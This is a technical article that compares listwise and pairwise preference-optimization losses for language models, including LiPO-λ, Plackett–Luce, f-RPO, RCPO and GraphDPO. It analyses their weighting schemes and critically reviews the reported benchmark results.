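L = Σ Δ_ij · log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), summed over pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/D | Lambda weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
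| A–B | 0.020 | 0.532 | 0.010 | 1% |
| A–C | 0.281 | 0.721 | 0.203 | 25% |
| A–D | 0.478 | 0.821 | 0.393 | 49% |
| B–C | 0.261 | 0.189 | 0.049 | 6% |
| B–D | 0.458 | 0.289 | 0.132 | 16% |
| C–D | 0.197 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 2% |

Equal weights would give each pair 17% of the total. The lambda weights reduce the share of the near-tie between A and B to 1% and give almost half of the total to the clearest pair. Pairs with equal labels drop out of the sum. In the code that Liu and colleagues published, LiPO-λ is the pairwise logistic loss with one extra argument.

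The weights change during training as the policy's ranking changes. If A fell to third place, behind B and C, the weight of the A–D pair would drop from 0.393 to 0.048, even though A would still be better than D by the same amount. The Plackett–Luce likelihood, by contrast, always builds its stages from the reward model's order. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on search in which weights based on the model's current ranking worked better than weights based on the labels' fixed order. At the first step, every log-ratio is zero, so all the responses tie and the weights depend on how the software breaks ties.

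### Two lists in the same order

Liu and colleagues show how much the label values matter with two example lists, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). Suppose the policy already ranks both lists correctly.

| Pair | Weight in the first list | Weight in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 0.305 | 0.005 |
| Best and worst | 0.706 | 0.014 |
| Middle and worst | 0.077 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.09 | 0.02 |

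The first list has about 51 times the total weight of the second. (These figures use natural logarithms, but the ratio is the same in any base.) A loss that uses only the ordering would treat the two lists alike. LiPO-λ therefore shifts training towards prompts whose responses differ clearly in quality, and towards the pairs that differ most clearly within each list.

LiPO-λ thus uses reward magnitudes, but in bounded form. If the reward model mistakenly gave A a reward of 200 instead of 2, A's label value would rise from 0.70 to 0.875 and could go no higher. In a list of eight, labels always lie between about 0.06 and 0.94. PRO's temperature has no such bound, and the same mistake would raise its largest multiplier from 3 to 201. In LiPO-λ, the mistake would still raise the weight of the A–B pair from 0.010 to 0.19, so a large reward error has more influence than it would in a loss that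 uses only the ordering.

The weights also don't change which response the loss favours. Every update to the A–B pair still favours A, so the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, as with the Plackett–Luce likelihood. LiPO-λ gives a near-tie little weight, but it doesn't train the policy to score A and B almost equally.

### Does the top of the list matter?

The discount makes sense for a search engine because people read results from the top. A chatbot usually shows one response, sampled from the policy, so the user has no list to read. Because LiPO-λ ranks by log-ratio, the response at the top of its list may not be the one the policy is most likely to generate.

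*Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) defends the discount by arguing that when people rank responses, they also give priority to the ones they like best. It reports that NDCG correlates more strongly with human preference win rates than the objectives of existing methods do. This supports using NDCG to evaluate a policy, but NDCG could be a good measure without being a good training loss.

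Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of the weight separately. One version kept the discount but treated all differences in gain as equal, and another kept the gains but treated all differences in discount as equal. The full weight did best on both of their datasets, so the discount seems to have helped, whether or not its justification from search applies here.

### Seven losses on the same data

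For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter ranking model like SLiC-HF's. Its labels matched human choices on 69.75% of dialogue pairs, a lower rate than on summaries. The pairwise losses used every pair in the list, which made them stronger baselines than if they had used the usual single pair per prompt.

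The table gives win rates against the dataset's target texts. The proxy is the ranking model that labelled the training data. AutoSxS is an independent judge, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 prompted with a few worked examples. It judges each pair of texts eight times, four times in each order.

| Loss | Reddit, proxy | Reddit, AutoSxS | Dialogue, proxy | Dialogue, AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
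| Squared error | 49.43% | 39.94% | 57.55% | 21.97% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 64.14% | 49.28% | 71.35% | 25.72% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.40% | 58.60% | 73.21% | 28.87% |
| Margin loss | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| Pairwise logistic loss | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| Plackett–Luce likelihood | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

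LiPO-λ came first in every column. On Reddit, it led by about two points with the proxy but only about one with AutoSxS, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top four losses overlap. The result is clearer on dialogue, where LiPO-λ led the pairwise logistic loss by 3.1 points with AutoSxS and the two intervals do not overlap.

The Plackett–Luce likelihood did no better than the pairwise logistic loss, so a listwise loss isn't always an improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it ignores label values. But the softmax loss uses label values, and it did much worse than either. In the running example, the softmax loss is lowest when A's score is 0.03 above B's and 1.27 above D's. The Plackett–Luce likelihood doesn't produce finite, graded gaps like these when the order never varies. Liu and colleagues explain the softmax loss's poor results by saying that it works best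 when only a few items have high labels, as with clicks on search results, while sampled responses are usually all plausible.

The LiPO paper concludes from the pointwise results that label values alone are not enough and comparisons are essential. The scale of the targets suggests another explanation for the squared-error loss's poor result. This loss pulls each policy score towards its label, and the labels average 0.5. With β = 0.05, a score of 0.5 means that a response has become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as under the reference model. The policy has little room to do this for typical samples, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. The sigmoid loss, which did better, can match an average label of 0.5 with a score of zero. Adding the same constant to every score changes both of these losses but not the pairwise and listwise losses, so only the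 pointwise losses have to fit the overall level of the scores.

### Human ratings

Liu and colleagues also showed people an anonymous response from each of the three approaches they considered strongest, and asked them to choose the best and rate all three from 1 to 5. Three people judged each set.

| Test | LiPO-λ | Pairwise logistic loss | Plackett–Luce likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 770 million parameters | 40% (3.80) | 19% (3.63) | 16% (3.67) |
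| Dialogue, 770 million parameters | 27% (3.72) | 20% (3.66) | 20% (3.66) |
| Reddit, 11 billion parameters | 27% (3.90) | 25% (3.86) | 19% (3.81) |

The first row is the best evidence for LiPO-λ, since raters chose its summaries about twice as often as those of either alternative. With the larger policy, its lead over the pairwise logistic loss was only two percentage points. AutoSxS gave LiPO-λ similarly small leads over the pairwise logistic loss for the 11-billion-parameter models, 1.4 points on Reddit and 1.0 on dialogue, and the intervals overlapped both times.

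Another test used the OpenAssistant dataset, in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt without scoring them, so the label values are always 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. LiPO-λ won 27.10% of comparisons judged by AutoSxS, the pairwise logistic loss 25.48% and the Plackett–Luce likelihood 23.54%. With only 155 validation prompts, the lead over the pairwise logistic loss amounts to two or three prompts. If the lead is real, it must come from the position-dependent weights, because the fixed label values don't show how close the responses were in quality.

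### What the baselines leave out

Liu and colleagues label the Plackett–Luce row "PRO", but the method they ran lacks most of what distinguishes PRO. It scores responses by log-ratio instead of average log-probability and has neither the temperature nor the supervised term. Judging by Song and colleagues' ablations, the missing supervised term probably matters more than the missing temperature. The comparison therefore shows how the bare Plackett–Luce likelihood performs rather than how PRO would have performed. Liu and colleagues' proof that the losses are equivalent covers only the listwise version of DPO. Their objection that PRO ignores label values is wrong for the full method, because PRO's temperature depends on reward gaps.

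The SLiC baseline is also modified. It uses the log-ratio as its score and drops SLiC-HF's supervised regularization term. SLiC-HF requires the better response to lead by 1 in log-probability, but this version requires a lead of 1 after the log-ratio is multiplied by 0.05, which is a lead of 20 in the log-ratio itself. To satisfy the loss, training has to increase the better response's probability relative to the worse one's by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The comparison does not include RRHF, although the margin loss resembles it.

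Liu and colleagues report only one value of β, 0.05, for all seven losses. Since β determines how far the policy must move to reach a given score, a single value may suit some losses better than others. Zhao, Wang and Yin tried four values of β with a small Qwen model in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025). The margin loss did best at 0.05 and every other loss at 0.1. In an earlier version of the work, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), the best values for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were 0.01 for DPO on a single pair and 0.05 for the other losses. These results don't show that tuning would have changed the order in LiPO's table, but it could have where losses differ by only one or two points.

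From each training run, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the ranking model, then reported that win rate. This makes all the proxy win rates optimistic, and people might prefer a different checkpoint. The same rule applied to every loss, so it doesn't obviously favour LiPO-λ. On dialogue, LiPO-λ's replies beat the target texts 92.60% of the time under the ranking model, but only 47.90% of the time under PaLM 2. The AutoSxS and human results therefore deserve more weight.

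The cleanest comparison is between LiPO-λ and the pairwise logistic loss, because they used the same responses, ranking model, policy score and pairs, and differed only in their weights. It suggests that lambda weights give a modest benefit, most clearly for the smaller policy. It doesn't show whether LiPO-λ would beat RRHF, SLiC-HF or PRO as originally designed.

### Training on NDCG itself

LiPO-λ uses DCG to weight pairs, while *Permutative Preference Alignment* replaces the pairs with a smooth version of NDCG. Zhao, Wang and Yin motivate this change by pointing to a weakness of averaging over pairs. For two responses, a DPO loss below log 2 guarantees the right order. In a longer list, correctly ordered pairs with large margins can bring the average loss below log 2 even when another pair is in the wrong order.

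Their loss uses the policy scores to estimate how likely each response is to occupy each position in the list, instead of sorting the responses into fixed positions. It averages the gains with these probabilities to get an expected gain for each position, then multiplies that by the position's discount. The sum of these products, divided by its highest possible value, approximates NDCG, and training maximizes this approximation. An extra step adjusts the probabilities so that they add up to one for each response. Without this step, the win rate of a small Qwen model against its starting point fell from 64.25% to 57.32%, measured with a preference model that was not used to label the data.

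A simpler approximation, ApproxNDCG, replaces only the position of each response:

τ̂(j) = 1 + Σ σ(α(s_i − s_j)), summed over i ≠ j

Each response with a clearly higher score adds nearly 1 to the position, and each with a clearly lower score adds nearly 0. With α = 25, the value Zhao, Wang and Yin used, the log-ratio scores in the running example give positions of 1.02, 2.05, 2.95 and 3.98.

Unlike the logistic loss, this approximation has almost no gradient once either response in a pair leads by enough. The slope of σ(αz) falls to 5% of its maximum at a lead of about 0.17, which limits how far the loss separates near-ties. However, the slope is just as small when the wrong response leads by 0.17, so the loss may do little to correct serious mistakes that a logistic loss would correct most strongly.

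This may be why the trained policies tended to get worse as Zhao, Wang and Yin made their smooth approximation follow true NDCG more closely. They point to the flat regions where the gradient vanishes, and to the harm of forcing a strict order on several good responses with similar labels. A rougher approximation has gentler slopes, so it gives the policy a usable gradient over a wider range of scores.

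Replacing the gain 2^ψ − 1 in LiPO with the label ψ itself lowered the win rate only slightly, from 64.25% to 63.49% with one judge and from 61.36% to 61.28% with another. A small effect is expected when labels lie between 0 and 1, because 2^ψ − 1 is nearly linear over that range. By contrast, search labels of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7, which are far from evenly spaced.

In a human evaluation with 20 raters and 300 pairs, raters preferred the new method to DPO 55% of the time and to LiPO-λ 54% of the time. The 300 pairs also included a third comparison, with the model before preference training. If each comparison had about 100 pairs, neither result is clearly different from an even split.

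### Ranking across languages

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, used lambda weights to address a different problem. A model that learned its preferences mostly in English may answer a Korean question badly, or in English. For each prompt in the target language, they ranked four responses from best to worst: the good answer in the target language, the good answer in English, the bad answer in the target language, and the bad answer in English. They chose this order themselves instead of using a reward model, and set the gains by hand at 9, 7, 5 and 4.

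Only differences between gains enter the lambda weight, so these values are equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and 0. The standard formula would give 7, 3, 1 and 0, which doubles the gap between the two good answers and puts more emphasis on language than on quality. With Llama-3-8B, the hand-set gains gave win rates 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than the standard gains in Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Bengali. In Swahili, the standard gains gave a win rate 4.3 points higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that a stronger push towards the right language may help when a model has seen little text in it.

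Their main experiments also replaced LiPO-λ's discount with one that depends on the distance between two responses in the policy's ranking:

|1/D(d) − 1/D(d + 1)|, where d = |τ(i) − τ(j)|

This factor is 0.53 for neighbours, 0.19 for responses two places apart and 0.10 for responses three places apart. In the running example, the factor for A and D would fall from 0.82 to 0.10 and the factor for C and D would rise from 0.10 to 0.53, moving the emphasis from the clearest pair to neighbours throughout the list. Lee and colleagues describe the original LambdaRank weight as a coarse bound on NDCG and the distance-based weight as a tighter one. Both worked well in their tests, and neither was better in every setting.

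Weighting all pairs equally did clearly worse than either, and the models again began to favour English. This supports the weighting, but equal weights also removed the hand-set gains, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the discount from that of the gains. The ranking loss also had a weight of only 0.2 in the objective, against 0.8 for a supervised term on the good answer in the target language.

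The method's advantage was largest in the languages the model knew least. The baseline used the same supervised weighting but applied DPO within each language. Compared with this baseline, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate over the fine-tuned starting model from 60.37% to 62.36% in Chinese, from 46.95% to 62.17% in Swahili and from 36.89% to 55.65% in Bengali. GPT-5 was the judge and had no part in ranking the responses, although it translated the training data. Much of the gain may come from comparing answers across languages, which the DPO baseline did not do, rather than from the lambda weights.

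## Do listwise losses beat pairwise losses on the same data?

Arguments for listwise losses often claim both that a ranked list carries more information than a single pair and that a loss over the whole list uses that information better than a pairwise loss applied to every pair in it. Many experiments compare a listwise loss with DPO trained on only the best and worst responses. This changes both the data and the loss, so a better result for the listwise loss could support either claim. Testing the second claim requires a pairwise loss trained on all the pairs. In LiPO's experiments, which used all the pairs, the Plackett–Luce likelihood and the pairwise logistic loss did about equally well.

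### The efficiency argument

A ranking of A, B, C and D contains six pairs, but the three comparisons between neighbours imply the other three. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A pairwise loss counts all six pairs as separate observations, while the Plackett–Luce likelihood treats the ranking as three successive choices.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to estimate a reward function from people's rankings of K responses. One estimator maximizes the joint likelihood of each ranking. The other splits each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and maximizes the product of their Bradley–Terry probabilities, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's reward model. Both converge on the true reward function as the number of rankings grows, but the joint estimator has the smaller variance in the limit.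 In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items, the joint estimator had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine items.

The size of the advantage is easy to derive for the special case in which all the candidates have equal true rewards. With H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, the variances of the estimates are proportional to

- (K − 1) / (K − H_K) for the joint likelihood
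- 4(K + 1) / (3K) for all pairs
- 2(K − 1) for one randomly chosen pair from each list

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of lists, so the ratios show how many times as many lists the pairwise estimators need to match the variance of the joint likelihood estimator.

| List length K | All pairs | One random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 times as many | 3.8 times as many |
| 5 | 1.09 | 5.4 |
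| 8 | 1.13 | 10.6 |

When training uses all the pairs, the ratio never exceeds 1.33, however long the list. Unequal rewards would change these figures, but here the first claim matters far more than the second. Using all the pairs recovers most of the information that single-pair training discards.

### Why the argument transfers poorly to sorted lists

The proof assumes many rankings drawn at random from the Plackett–Luce model and a reward that is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. For finite data, Zhu and colleagues could only prove an error bound for the joint estimator that grows with the square of K, while their bound for the pairwise estimator has no such factor. They attribute the extra factor to a loose proof.

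The first assumption usually fails for ranking losses, because a reward model sorts a given list the same way every time. A more efficient estimator then has no random variation in the order to average out, and the two losses differ mainly in how much they raise or lower each candidate's score. If A, B, C and D have equal policy scores, the pairwise logistic loss over all six pairs pushes those scores by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so it lowers the worst response as much as it raises the best. The Plackett–Luce likelihood lowers the worst response more than it raises the best (−1.08 against +0.75). The efficiency argument gives no reason to prefer either pattern.

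A better estimate of the reward also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons are used to estimate it. Their analysis addresses this by discounting actions that the data cover poorly. They think the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point serves a similar purpose.

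### Two tests against all pairs

Haldar and colleagues compared pairwise and listwise losses directly on language models in their f-RPO experiments. They trained one policy with pairwise DPO and another with the Plackett–Luce likelihood, using log-ratios as policy scores for both. Each training prompt had five responses ranked by a reward model, which gave ten pairs. The pairwise batches held 160 pairs and the listwise batches 16 lists, so the two policies could make the same number of updates from the same rankings. The table shows how well the rankings from these two policies and the two best versions of f-RPO correlate with the reward model's ranking on 369 test prompts, averaged over five training runs.

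| Loss | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce likelihood | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The Plackett–Luce likelihood did better at every model size, but by no more than 0.014. For the smallest and largest models, the difference is much larger than the variation between training runs. For the middle one, it is about one standard error. The standard errors don't include the uncertainty from having only 369 test prompts.

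A higher rank correlation also doesn't guarantee better text. Haldar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the Plackett–Luce policies with the same models before preference training on 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 48.57% of the time, which is no improvement. They don't report this win rate for pairwise DPO, so their results don't show whether the listwise loss produced better answers than DPO trained on all the pairs.

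Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, did compare the text and found a much larger difference. In their framework, RCPO, an annotator or reward model picks the best response to a prompt, or ranks the best few and leaves the rest unordered. Training then maximizes the probability of that choice or ranking under a statistical model. With the Plackett–Luce model, the likelihood of a ranking of the top two of five responses is the product of the first two factors of the usual likelihood for a full ranking.

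They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model supplying the choices. As a baseline, they trained DPO on the seven pairs implied by each top-two ranking: the best response beats the other four, and the second-best beats the remaining three. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, an older GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, and the dataset's preferred responses on UltraFeedback.

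| Loss and training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.24% | 40.24% | 32.6% | 62.36% |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.02% | 38.47% | 29.6% | 51.95% |
| Plackett–Luce, best response only | 41.33% | 48.08% | 35.6% | 64.64% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.12% | 47.69% | 35.8% | 64.01% |
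| Mallows, one pair | 39.33% | 48.71% | 36.5% | 66.28% |
| Mallows, top two | 41.95% | 53.01% | 37.2% | 68.91% |

With the same top-two rankings, the Plackett–Luce likelihood beat pairwise DPO by 6 to 12 points in every column. This is weaker support for the second claim than the margin alone would be, because DPO also did worse with seven pairs per prompt than with one, by 8 points on the length-adjusted measure and 10 on UltraFeedback. That is odd if the extra pairs are informative, and LiPO's pairwise baseline showed no comparable weakness.

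One possible cause is overtraining. Seven pairs per prompt give seven times as many training examples, so the policy would receive seven times as many updates if the batch size and number of passes stayed the same. Haldar and colleagues enlarged the pairwise batches to compensate, and found only a small gap. The large gap in the RCPO results may therefore reflect how the policy was trained on many correlated pairs more than the information in a joint likelihood.

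The Plackett–Luce policies had about the same length-adjusted win rate as DPO on one pair but a much higher unadjusted one, so longer answers probably account for much of their apparent advantage on AlpacaEval. When the Plackett–Luce likelihood ranked the second-best response as well as the best one, three of the four win rates fell slightly.

### Listwise methods built from pairs

The largest gains in these two papers came from losses that are sums over pairs, although their developers present them as methods for ranked data.

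f-RPO starts from the idea that each response in a list plays two roles, as the preferred response when compared with those below it and as the rejected response when compared with those above it. The loss estimates how far apart the distributions of preferred and rejected responses are. The f in the name stands for a family of such distances, called f-divergences, which includes total variation and reverse KL. Haldar and colleagues write the loss rank by rank, but the weights on the lower-ranked responses add up to 1 at each rank, so it can be rearranged into a sum over all pairs. For total variation, this gives

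L = ½ Σ w_ij · (σ(s_j) − σ(s_i)), summed over pairs with i ranked above j

Pairs that are far apart in the ordering tend to get larger weights. For a list of four, the weights are 0.08 for A–B, 0.17 for A–C, 0.25 for A–D, 0.11 for B–C, 0.22 for B–D and 0.17 for C–D. With reverse KL, the weights are the same and the term for each pair is e^(−s_i) + s_j.

In the f-RPO experiments, the choice of pair loss and weights mattered more than the choice between pairs and lists. On the smallest model, replacing pairwise DPO with the Plackett–Luce likelihood raised the rank correlation by 0.013, while replacing it with the reverse-KL version of f-RPO raised it by 0.065. On the largest model, the best gains from these two kinds of change were 0.005 and 0.038, respectively.

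DPO's loss on a pair depends on the difference between the two scores, but f-RPO's pair losses act on each score separately. With total variation, the net weights in a list of four are +0.50 for A, +0.25 for B, −0.11 for C and −0.64 for D. The loss raises A and B relative to the reference model and lowers C and D, even if their scores are already in the right order. Adding the same amount to every score can therefore change the loss. f-RPO's loss has a similar form to the pointwise losses that did worst in LiPO's comparison, although those fitted each score to a label value instead of using weights based on rank.

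The gains in text quality were large for some models. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against the same model before preference training.

| Loss | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce likelihood | 56.50% | 51.30% | 68.91% | 48.57% |
| Mallows | 58.80% | 61.73% | 83.16% | 50.80% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.10% | 69.13% | 88.26% | 51.18% |
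| f-RPO, total variation | 81.24% | 65.84% | 94.84% | 55.27% |

The starting models had no instruction training, which left a lot of room for easy improvement. All the losses used the same learning rate and value of β, although their gradients differ greatly in size, so tuning each loss separately might narrow the gaps. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with the total-variation version gave the best overall rank correlation, but the model ranked the best response first in only 28.40% of lists, slightly below the 29.27% before training. With the Plackett–Luce likelihood, the model ranked the best response first in 30.46% of lists.

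The Mallows rows in both tables come from RCPO. Tang and Feng use a variant of the Mallows model in which the chance of choosing a response depends only on its rank. Each step down the ranking multiplies the chance by a number φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the chances of choosing A, B, C and D are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The Plackett–Luce model with the rewards in the running example gives 46%, 42%, 10% and 2%, because its chances depend on the gaps between rewards, and A and B have similar rewards. Tang and Feng argue that ignoring these gaps makes the Mallows model more robust to noisy feedback.

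When the feedback is only the best of the list, the resulting loss is

L = −log φ(x) · Σ σ(s_i − s_best), summed over the other responses

This loss is again a sum over pairs. For the top two of five, it compares the best response with the second-best, with a weight of 4, and the second-best with each of the other three, with a weight of 1. The factor −log φ(x) gives more weight to prompts with clearer preferences, which RCPO estimates from how predictable the text is to the language model. Before weighting, each pair contributes between 0 and 1, and its gradient is largest when the two scores are equal. A pair that the policy orders wrongly by a wide margin therefore has a small gradient, whereas DPO would give it the largest. This limits the harm from a wrong label but also weakens the correction when the label is right.

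The Mallows loss on a single pair beat the Plackett–Luce likelihood on top-two rankings in three of the four columns of the RCPO table. Here too, the shape of the loss seems to matter at least as much as the extra information in the list. Tang and Feng also kept the number of responses at five and varied how much of the ordering the Mallows loss used. The win rate on Arena-Hard was 36.3% with only the best response, 37.2% with the top two, 37.7% with the top three and 37.4% with the full ordering. These differences are well within the margin of error.

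The advantage over DPO was less consistent on other models. With Gemma-2-9B, DPO on one pair had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 58.01%, against 55.64% for the top-two Mallows loss. With Mistral-7B, the Mallows loss scored 6 points higher than DPO on the same measure, but the two were level on Arena-Hard.

### When many responses tie

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check often gives several responses the same score. If three of eight answers are correct, only 15 of the 28 pairs differ in score, and a strict ordering has to rank the other 13 arbitrarily.

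Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, address this with a method called GraphDPO. It groups responses with equal scores and compares each response only with those in worse groups:

ℓ_i = −s_i + log(e^(s_i) + Σ e^(s_k)), summed over responses k in worse groups

The total loss averages these terms over all responses that have at least one response ranked below them. If there are no ties, it equals the Plackett–Luce loss divided by K − 1, so any advantage of GraphDPO over that loss must come from how it handles ties or from the rescaling.

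The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and sampled eight new responses per prompt from the policy as it changed during training. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and APPS contains programming tasks. The experiments labelled mathematics responses only by correctness and ranked programs by the share of tests they passed.

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
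|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.89% | 32.80% | 44.22% |
| DPO, best and worst response | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| Plackett–Luce likelihood | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| LiPO | 89.65% | 85.40% | 68.96% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

(The MATH-500 gains may partly reflect shorter reasoning, because answers had a limit of 2,000 tokens and the model was built to reason at length.)

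The strict Plackett–Luce likelihood used all eight responses while DPO used two, but it clearly beat DPO only on GSM8K. The extra responses helped little when many of the comparisons they added were arbitrary. GraphDPO used the same eight responses and beat the Plackett–Luce likelihood by 3.6 to 5.1 points.

A comparison with only two responses per prompt shows the effect of ties more directly. When one answer is correct and the other incorrect, GraphDPO and the Plackett–Luce likelihood both reduce to DPO's loss. They differ only when the answers tie. GraphDPO then skips the pair, and the strict likelihood ranks one answer above the other. GraphDPO reached 88.78% on GSM8K and the strict likelihood 86.7%. If the starting model solved training problems as often as test problems, at least 69% of its pairs would tie, with both answers right or both wrong. The comparison used one training run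 per method, so the exact gap is uncertain, but ranking tied answers is a plausible cause.

Liu, Sun and colleagues cite their results as evidence that preference graphs are better than pairwise and listwise losses. They didn't run the most informative pairwise baseline, which would apply the logistic loss to every pair of responses except those with tied scores. Their claim that LiPO requires a strict ordering is wrong for LiPO-λ as published, since pairs with equal labels drop out of its loss. GraphDPO's lead of 2 to 4 points over LiPO therefore needs another explanation, such as the joint normalization over worse responses, the weights or the tuning.

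They also report that on APPS, GraphDPO's gain over the starting model grew with the number of distinct score levels among a prompt's samples, from 16.8 points for two levels to 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. The group with four or more levels has only 13 prompts. The two-level group apparently includes prompts on which every sample tied, because it has 329 of the 400 prompts, but fewer than half of all prompts had two or more levels. Without the same breakdown for another loss, the trend could also reflect which problems had the most room for improvement.

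### Later benchmarks of RRHF and SLiC-HF

In SimPO's 2024 benchmarks, RRHF and SLiC-HF improved on the starting models but usually trailed DPO. The newer RCPO experiments had similar results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a more recent reward model and judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.76% | 23.6% | 42.51% |
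| RRHF | 31.04% | 27.1% | 44.28% |
| SLiC-HF | 31.04% | 26.9% | 44.09% |
| DPO | 41.24% | 32.6% | 62.36% |
| SimPO | 44.15% | 33.5% | 50.17% |

Tang and Feng had no stake in RRHF or SLiC-HF, but they were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune these baselines well. The AlpacaEval results for RRHF and SLiC-HF are identical to two decimal places, including the unadjusted win rates and standard errors. Either the two policies gave almost the same answers or one set of figures was copied by mistake, so we can't tell from the table which margin loss is better. The gap between these two methods and DPO is much larger, about 10 points on AlpacaEval and 18 on UltraFeedback.

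## List length: what more candidates add

The PRO and LiPO papers both argue for longer lists, but a longer list changes the training data in several ways at once. Its best response is likely to be better, it contains more comparisons and more near-ties, and its best and worst responses are further apart. The table gives the average size of each effect for independent samples whose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

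| List length K | Reward of the best response | Pairs | Pairs less than 0.1 apart | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 28 | 1.6 | 2.85 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2,016 | 114 | 4.69 |

The reward of the best response rises more slowly as the number of samples, K, grows. It increases by 0.86 from K = 2 to K = 8, and by 0.92 over the next 56 samples. A better top response helps most when a supervised term trains directly on it. Pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards mainly add noise. Pairs with a wide gap in reward give reliable comparisons, although the policy may already rank those pairs correctly.

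Near-ties are common even in short lists from very different models. Haldar and colleagues collected five responses to each of 3,854 prompts. The median gap between the best and worst reward was 17.93, but 11.52% of the lists contained two identical rewards. The reward model used a low-precision number format that can only represent values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Keeping only lists whose neighbouring rewards differed by at least 0.5 removed 41% of the lists. The same rule would remove a larger share of longer lists, because each added response narrows the gaps.

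### The cost of more candidates

Sampling compute grows in proportion to K. For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries for each of 123,169 posts, about a million in all, which is roughly as many as the earlier PPO work used. With 64 per post, the total would be 7.9 million. Drawing several samples for one prompt takes less compute than drawing the same number for separate prompts, because the system can process the prompt once and reuse the result.

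The number of calls needed to label a list depends on the judge. A pointwise reward model scores each response once, so 64 candidates need 64 calls, and SLiC-HF's tournament needs 63. LiPO's label values require a table of win probabilities with K² entries, which is 64 for eight candidates and 4,096 for 64. The table includes self-comparisons and both orders of each pair, but even one judgement per pair would take 28 calls for eight candidates and 2,016 for 64. Liu and colleagues list this quadratic growth as a limitation. They note that offline training needs the comparisons only once, before training starts, and suggest estimating the label values from a subset of them.

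With a ranking loss, the policy computes each response's log-probability only once per update, however many pairs the loss forms. Splitting the list into separate pairs takes more compute. For example, five responses form ten pairs, so the policy would process 20 responses instead of five.

### RRHF as a best-of-n learner

Yuan and colleagues noticed that the average reward of an RRHF policy was close to the average of the highest reward in each training list, and concluded that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling. The table gives some of their results, with rewards averaged over prompts.

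| Starting model | Candidates | All candidates | Best in each list | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2 from the dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | 4 from diverse beam search | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | 4 from diverse beam search, 2 from the dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | 4 from ordinary beam search, 2 from the dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| LLaMA | 2 from the dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
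| LLaMA | 4 from diverse beam search, 2 from the dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |

(The −1.02 comes from one of the three runs that averaged −1.03.)

In every experiment that sampled once from the starting model, the trained policy's reward was within 0.08 of the best-in-list average. The gap was larger when responses were resampled from the trained policy. By the third round, the best-in-list average was −0.65 and the policy's reward was −0.94.

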